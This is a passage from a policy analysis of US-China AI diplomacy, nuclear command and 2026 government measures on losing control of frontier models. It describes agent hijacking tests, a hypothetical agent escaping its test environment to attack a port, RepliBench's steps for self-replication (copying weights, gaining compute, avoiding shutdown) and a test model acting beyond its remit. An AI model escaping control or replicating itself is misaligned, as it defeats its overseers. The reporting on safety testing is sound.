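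Engineers can't measure the error rate well either. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that little data exists for training and testing AI in nuclear command systems, so a model may do well in simulated operations but fail in real ones. RSIS also notes that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a person's, which encourages operators under pressure to trust it too much.

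In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He distrusted the new system and thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. If a model had combined the satellite and radar data into one score, Petrov would have had less independent evidence to check the alarm against. A model that had learned what convinces officers might not have reported so few missiles.

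The American formula handles warnings better than the Lima sentence because it requires a human in the loop for "informing" the president. An officer would have to examine the warning before it reached the president. This helps if the officer has raw data and time to study it. An officer who sees only the model's conclusion and has a minute to approve it would add little judgment.

A state can also give its leader more time by building forces that survive a first strike. The 2022 review states that the United States can launch while under attack but doesn't rely on doing so, and that its forces could withstand a first strike. A president with enough missile submarines at sea can wait 30 minutes to see whether anything lands. China has had a smaller and more vulnerable arsenal, and the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move toward launching on warning, before enemy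 missiles arrive. The more China depends on launching on warning, the more it matters how its warning system works, and the Lima sentence leaves that entirely to China.

AI might also make false alarms rarer. A good model could recognize a reflection that an older program would mistake for a launch. It could also detect a real launch sooner, giving the president extra minutes to think. But leaders might not get to use those minutes, because if one side's warning system lets it respond faster, the other side may feel it has to respond faster too.

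### What Congress and the Trump administration did next

On December 23, 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 became law. Section 1638 of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Under this principle, a person must act before a weapon fires, which the Patriot missile system's automatic mode does not require.

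Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the clause to the Lima agreement, but the clause mostly repeats existing American policy. The Pentagon can't waive it because it is a statute, but it is weak because it only states what "should" happen, gives no official a duty to check, and sets no penalty. It protects nuclear safeguards, the validation of orders, and the "execution" of a decision, but not the information a president receives. The same section expresses Congress's view that AI could strengthen early warning networks, the use that caused the false alarm described above.

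The Trump administration has kept the broader policy, although Sullivan could offer no assurance that it would. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration promised in a May 2026 report for another Non-Proliferation Treaty conference to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. This is better evidence of a lasting American interest than the Lima sentence alone, because the new administration had thrown out many of Biden's other AI policies.

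China repeated the principle in more general terms in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be kept under human control. Chinese diplomats had been saying something close to this at the UN for years. Russia, India and Pakistan have also made statements about human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's list has no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

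### How the nuclear powers voted

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. These networks warn of attacks, help leaders decide and carry their orders. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges other countries to make similar ones. It goes well beyond Lima by demanding "human control and oversight" of the command systems themselves. It also mentions shortened response times, misleading outputs and people's tendency to trust automation, all of which appear in the false alarm above.

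The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which quoted the 2024 agreement between the United States and China with approval, on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command systems, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. None of these objections was to human control itself. The objection about benefits has some merit, since AI might prevent some false alarms. But the resolution isn't legally binding and doesn't forbid AI in these systems, so voting for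 it would have constrained them very little. The nuclear powers seem to have wanted to avoid being expected to explain to others how their command systems work.

The United States also reversed its position on a broader resolution about military AI. It voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against this one in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which passed it 166–5. The United States objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

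The REAIM summits lost support at about the same time. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones to accept them. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsements, including those of Britain, France and Pakistan. The declaration was the first of the three summit documents to have neither American nor Chinese support (RSIS, 2026).

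### Cheap, but perhaps useful

A skeptic would say that Biden and Xi each promised to keep doing what they already wanted to do. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, and the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to give software the power to use its most important weapons. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk that either side would do so.

Nobody can check the promise either. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a program needs human approval before it sends an order. An inspector would need access to the other side's command system, which a nuclear power would be very reluctant to show an enemy, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones weren't holding talks on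 how to put the principle into practice.

These criticisms are right, but the sentence still has some value. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) confirms that China had never made this statement before. A promise that suits the state making it is also easier to believe. If American planners feared that China was automating its nuclear response, they might want to speed up their own, and Chinese planners could reason the same way. Hearing that the other side also wants a human to decide may reduce that pressure a little, even without inspections.

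China's statement is probably more informative than America's. The strongest military reason to automate retaliation is the fear that a surprise attack will kill the leaders before they can give an order. The United States had less reason to fear this because it had many submarines and a large arsenal. China had a smaller force and so, in theory, a stronger reason to automate, which makes its rejection of a fully automatic launch slightly more surprising.

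The sentence also gives negotiators a starting point. They could agree that officers must see raw sensor data as well as a model's conclusions, or that at least one warning channel must work without AI. Each government could adopt such rules without showing the other its software. Since the 2024 agreement, American officials have described a wider understanding with Beijing about military decisions made with AI, but specific rules like these would be more useful than more statements of principle.

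### Did either side give anything up?

There is no public sign that either country canceled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of the Lima agreement. The United States already had a stricter policy than the agreement required. It made a small diplomatic concession by accepting narrower wording than it had used with Britain and France, but this had no effect on its forces. It also kept its limits on chip exports, which Xi criticized at the Lima meeting.

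China gave up a little more than the United States, since it had avoided this commitment for months and had now made it at the highest level. The statement would be embarrassing if a Chinese leader ever wanted an automatic nuclear response, though that may never happen.

An older American measure is better evidence that a government will commit resources to this kind of control. In its defense act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required an independent review of the safety and reliability of US nuclear weapons, command networks and warning systems. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, welcomed this "fail-safe review" as a way to strengthen protection against false warnings and blunders, and urged other nuclear states to conduct their own. Such a review takes money and staff, and it may find faults that are expensive to fix. China has not announced one, and the Lima statement didn't require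 it to. Nor did the statement require China to decide who should check an AI warning before it reaches Xi.

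## What have Washington and Beijing said together about advanced AI in 2026?

After Lima, the two governments made no new agreement on AI for about 18 months. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the sentence on nuclear weapons their only concrete understanding on AI up to that point. It also notes that the talks begun in Geneva in 2024 ended when the administration changed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's transition team to continue the talks, and who recalled that the new administration's view was "far more laissez-faire". Trump and Xi then discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

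### Mythos and the May summit

Both governments became more interested in talking after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says that Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out, but later began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed to them. On the Sunday before Trump's trip, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel for AI like those it had in other areas.

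Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Asked about AI at a daily briefing on May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. He discussed AI's development and governance but did not mention weapons or human control. Almost two months later, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, could still find few details about the dialogue.

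At the earlier talks in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw those talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. In 2026 both governments fixed the mismatch by assigning the talks to their economic negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, though neither man is in charge of weapons or model testing.

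### Two nearly identical texts in September

Bessent and He were due to meet in New York on the weekend of September 19. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent said before the meeting that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" and expected to cover both open and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer can't withdraw it later. The Chinese Foreign Ministry had pushed back that week against American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

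China's Commerce Ministry later described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met.

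The presidents sounded further apart. On September 24 Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). At the White House that day, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'* (2026)). Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that in the talks that followed, he said the two countries should build on their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". Trump may have meant only that neither country wanted restrictions from the other. Otherwise, his account of China's position is hard to reconcile with Xi's public remarks.

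As the summit ended on September 25, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Late that evening the White House published a summary of the visit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. China's State Council published its own version the next day. Greer may have been right, since both ideas seem to have come out of the New York talks and the presidents may simply have approved them.

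*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese passages, which match almost sentence for sentence. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a next exchange in November, and a planned "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Like the Lima readouts, they come close to a joint statement.

The obvious difference is that the American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI that far surpasses humans, but Trump adopted the term because he dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and his administration now applies it to the technology in general. An "SI incident" could therefore involve quite an ordinary program. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI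 safety channel* (2026). The State Council didn't use it the next day, and neither did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Xi may have agreed only that Americans could use the term. Either way, the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other agreements that only the American side has announced.

### How the incident channel might work

Bessent said in November that the channel would let the two sides alert each other directly to serious incidents. The September texts don't include the word "serious", define an incident, name the offices that will run the channel, or set out what either side must do after an alert. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told ThePrint before the summit that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important starting point. Neither government has promised such a channel, which would do much more than a phone line.

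Nuclear agreements can be much more specific than this channel, which some coverage compared to a nuclear hotline. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. A missile launch is easy to define, and the government that orders it knows about it in advance. If an AI system does something nobody planned, company employees will probably be the first to find out.

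Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into the servers of a port operator in Ningbo, and the cranes stop. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to a data center in Virginia. If nobody in Washington calls, Beijing may well conclude that the United States is attacking China.

A call could prevent that, but the company would first have to notice what its agent had done and tell the government, which the September texts do not require. An official would then have to decide that the incident was worth reporting and know whom to call. China's trade negotiators, its internet regulator and its army would each handle the news differently. Whoever answered would also have to believe the caller, which could be difficult because a real attacker might also claim that it was an accident.

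The Chinese side would want to know which network addresses to block and whether any copies of the agent were still running. The company could shut down the model if it ran only on the company's own computers. But if somebody in a third country had downloaded an open model, neither government could be sure of stopping it, and an alert would only give the other side time to prepare.

Both governments also have reasons not to call, because a report reveals what a country's models can do and where its safeguards failed. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued at an event that Chow covered that the dialogue helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, and perhaps exploit them. Her argument gives Americans a good reason to attend, but it would make Chinese officials who read it more guarded.

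Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Routine reports of minor incidents would help each side judge whether the other tells the truth. Even with a line in place, a call may go unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident looked like an attack.

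### Bessent's speech on November 10

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before companies release them and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

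The line about testing matters most for frontier models, because it concerns what developers do before releasing a model. In an exchange, American testers might explain how they measure whether a model can break into a network, and Chinese testers could run a similar test on their own models. Some details would have to stay secret, since a good test for dangerous knowledge can also teach it. But Bessent was describing what he expected, in prepared remarks to an American audience, and the Chinese texts from September and November don't mention testing.

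Bessent may have deliberately chosen "judgment" over "control". American diplomats have long objected to "human control" in talks on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon removed "control" from part of its directive in 2023. Xi says "human control" every time. The Treasury may not have had any of this in mind, but if negotiators ever try to write a shared sentence about AI in general, they will probably have to argue about the word "control".

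### Shenzhen, and what Bessent said the next day

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't report a reply from Trump. It uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" for an action plan on the relationship as a whole, so it could have described AI the same way.

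Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese readout doesn't mention the guardrails.

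Bessent described a more specific agreement on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These quotations come from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

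Bessent's three versions differ in what they cover. The first covers "any" military decision, which would include a Patriot battery automatically firing at an incoming missile, unless an operator who can stop it counts as "involved". The other two cover only "major" actions, so they probably wouldn't apply to the battery. They might also permit many small autonomous attacks that add up to a major one.

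"Involved" is also a weak requirement. It could mean approving each target, launching the operation, or being in the room, so neither the United States nor China would have to change any weapon it is known to have. If Anthropic's chief executive is right that a human made the final decision in the Minab school strike, that strike would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions. The hypothetical desert drone that hunts for missile launchers by itself would too, because an officer sends it out.

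*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is still plausible that Xi agreed to something like it, because China had called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" a year earlier. But the evidence is a single account of a private conversation, given by the US Treasury secretary, who does not oversee the military. The evidence from Lima was stronger because both governments published the same sentence.

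### What each government has published

Both governments have put only the September dialogue and incident channel into matching texts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI (May) | Before the summit, an official says the White House wants an AI channel | Leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" |
| Dialogue (September) | The countries "established" an "SI Dialogue" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
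| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Texts keep "AI" |
| Testing before release (November) | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | No mention in the Shenzhen readout |
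| Human authority over AI in general | Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi wants AI "always" under "human control" |
| Military decisions (November) | Bessent describes an agreement on television | No mention in the Shenzhen readout |

### Whether the November round took place

By early December neither government appeared to have announced a November session of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may have talked there, or the two sides may be counting the presidents' conversation as that session. If officials held a separate round, neither government published a text from it. The incident channel's status is also unclear. On November 10 Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

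Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. They will probably not settle the fate of their tariff truce until then, according to AsiaOne. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs until January 10, 2027, so the presidents will have to divide their time between AI and a trade deadline. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy.

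### Guardrails, chips and the American lead

Trump has shown little enthusiasm for limits on AI. In September he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and after that month's summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Mills reports that Trump described the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has done harm, which is a poor substitute for testing the model first. The Pentagon's January memorandum shows the same priorities.

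The administration also placed further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said on CNBC that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was still the H200, which he described as second-tier, and that buying it required a license. In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

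He saw no conflict between this competition and the military understanding, and in that case he is probably right. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline open during their arms race. Two rivals competing to build better computers can likewise agree that humans should decide whether to launch attacks.

Testing before release is harder to reconcile with a race, because testing takes time. If American officials believe safety depends on staying ahead, they will be reluctant to hold back a model while China catches up, and Chinese officials who fear falling further behind will be just as reluctant. A large lead could help if the leading country used some of it for testing, but Bessent didn't propose that. The chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to share test results with a government that is trying to slow it down.

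### Shared interests and weak commitments

Analysts who take the talks seriously mostly point to self-interest. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both governments want to be able to manage a crisis that crosses their borders. Lee thinks China has a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication because its own networks are exposed. Paul Triolo, also at the Asia Society, went further in the same DigiChina forum, proposing that Washington consider whether China could use models like Mythos for defense. This is technically plausible, since a model that finds a flaw in a Chinese telecom network could help the network's owner fix it. But the United States would be giving a rival a tool that finds flaws in American networks equally well.

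Sarah Kreps of Cornell University accepts that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but told ABC News that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that Triolo also had modest expectations for the first meeting and thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. They have not published any agreement on those terms.

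So far Kreps's assessment fits the evidence better. Neither government has had to delay a model, open a laboratory or accept a duty to report anything, and all they have visibly given up is some officials' time. The shared interest may still be real. Beijing was skeptical of Mythos at first and then agreed to talks within weeks, which suggests that Chinese officials had begun to see a danger to China itself. But both governments seem to worry most about a cyberattack, or an accident that one side mistakes for a cyberattack. Either could want protection from that without caring much about whether its own models are aligned.

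The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva talks ended when one president left office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. The incident channel would be more likely to last if permanent staff on both sides ran it and had a written list of what to report.

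## What have governments done about losing control of frontier models?

A frontier model can do harm because somebody tells it to, or because it does something nobody intended. Most official measures address misuse. The United States, China and Britain have also done some work on models that act against their overseers. This work ranges from two definitions in a presidential memorandum to a British institute that funds alignment research.

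### What replaced Biden's memorandum

In October 2024, Joe Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, the industry's main contact for voluntary government tests. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was supposed to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models.

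On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 and rescinded its "associated guidance" through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House said NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz, who was responsible for the weapons directive under Biden, sees "more continuity than change" in the policy itself.

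The new memorandum requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is controllable if people can monitor how it works and what results it produces, and intervene to correct it. It is steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, so the president's memorandum looks like a partial correction. It doesn't specify how to measure steerability, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it in a frontier model.

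The order binds the agencies, but companies only through their contracts. Agencies must prioritize research on all four properties, "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they get no extra money for it unless Congress provides some.

Much of the order's section on assurance concerns outside interference with AI systems. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system the troops depend on. The definition of incident response covers lost performance and lost data, whether from malfunctions or attacks. If an AI agent scheduled supply convoys flawlessly but also gave itself access to accounts it didn't need, an official could argue that there was no incident to respond to, because the system had lost neither performance nor data.

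Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the order moves testing from a civilian standards body into the agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. The clear advantage is that the people who will rely on a model can test it on their own networks and refuse to pay for one that fails. But the agencies have no contract for a model that a company uses only internally, and developers first find out what a new model does by using it internally.

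### Research for the battlefield, and a committee on future AI

The administration had already given a military reason for studying how models work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 points out that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other fields where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testers. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers use "AI control" to mean safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them, such as having a second model check its work.

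The argument is that understanding a model makes it possible to use it more, so it should appeal to officials who have no interest in AI safety for its own sake. A general who wants an AI agent to help plan a campaign needs to know when it will fail. But the plan only recommends this research, without setting a budget or deadline, and lists it among dozens of items on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy.

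In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that its members would be "top brass". The committee's tasks include forecasting how AI will develop, assessing what adversaries are building, and writing policies to reduce the risks.

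This is one of the few binding American measures that cover more than the models already in use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, describe it alongside the act's framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses now.

However, the committee's job is to plan, and Congress did not give it the power to stop a purchase. Lawfare notes that the act doesn't define artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that could do most of the mental work people do. One member might think it is decades away, while another might think the Pentagon already has it on its networks. If the members don't agree on a definition early, they could produce a policy for a system that none of them expects to deal with.

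### What American testers look for

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks. Its agreements with developers to test models before release are voluntary and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

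Some of its work still bears on control. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including a test of "hijacking", in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. An agent that a stranger can redirect is not under its owner's control. But the danger in that test came from a person with bad intentions, and an agent that resisted every hijacker could still pursue a goal its developer never intended.

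An executive order of June 2, 2026 expanded government testing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, with a classified process for measuring the model's capabilities. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory license or permit. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets this order and the June memorandum together as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance", after a year and a half in which the administration had left developers fairly free.

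The administration finalized the tests in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they measure hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A test of hacking ability would show how much damage such a model could do, but not whether it would break into a system without being told to.

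Outsiders can't check whether the framework covers more than that, because the White House didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of risks the tests cover or to what happens when a model fails.

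Since then the administration has paid more attention to models' own behavior. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. This accord is also voluntary. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The case was closer to loss of control than to misuse, because nobody had used the model as a weapon.

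The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". It also warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. But it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, will build the system through which companies report incidents. He has the technical staff to use the reports, but he works for the department that labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Executives may hesitate to send him details of an incident, especially if their company could lose its contracts as a result. Aviation regulators address this problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes, and Michael could offer companies similar protection.

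### China's frameworks and its safety association

China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes loss of control more vividly than any official American text. A national committee that sets cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024. That version lists, as a long-term risk, that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This risk appears near the end, after problems such as bias and leaked data, and the framework recommends little specific to it.

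Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical points, and that operators have "circuit breakers" and one-step shutdowns for extreme situations. "Control" here clearly means control over the AI system, unlike in many of the Chinese texts that call for "controllable" AI.

The framework is voluntary, but it could lead to stricter rules. The same committee's thresholds for what chatbots may and may not answer began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard the following year. China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks, and a practice guide from the standards committee describes how providers of generative AI should grade security incidents and respond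 to them. Providers will probably use the guide mostly for incidents involving forbidden content, leaked data or hacking. The early warning system that Xi requested in April 2025 would probably build on these documents.

A circuit breaker works only on computers that the operator controls, and many of China's best models are open, so anyone can run them on their own computers. If the standards committee ever turns version 2.0 into binding rules, it will have to decide whether developers must test models for dangerous behavior before publishing them, since developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Such a rule would have a drawback for China, because open models have won its companies users all over the world.

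The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is Beijing's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, so it can represent China abroad without running its own tests. An anonymous analyst in ChinaTalk described it in 2025 as mostly a "talk shop" for dealing with foreigners. That was fair to the association itself, but some of its members do technical work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 that set warning thresholds for deception and self-replication, and tested a range of models against it.

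Chinese work on this problem also has a thin connection to the military. ChinaTalk's analyst notes that Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countering the security risks of artificial general intelligence. He also directs a laboratory in Shenzhen with ties to the armed forces.

### Britain pays for alignment research

The British government has gone furthest in funding research on loss of control. Its AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, but ministers justify it on national security grounds. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to crime and cyberattacks. The institute kept the teams that work on alignment and on controlling models that can't be trusted.

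In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. To do this, a model would need to obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, install them elsewhere, and avoid being shut down. RepliBench has 65 tasks covering these steps, grouped into 20 families. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. The researchers concluded that no model could yet complete the whole sequence, but that models might soon gain the missing skills.

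Like the American hacking tests, those tests measure a model's ability rather than its inclination. But they cover what a model might do by itself, and their results give a government some warning. If a model can't copy itself out of a laboratory, its overseers needn't worry much about whether it would try. Models have become much more capable since early 2025, so the results are probably less reassuring now.

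The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Canada's safety institute, several charities, and companies including Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft have contributed money or computing power. A grant might pay a mathematician to study how a person could check an argument made by an AI that knows far more than they do, which is the part of alignment that testing a finished model can't solve.

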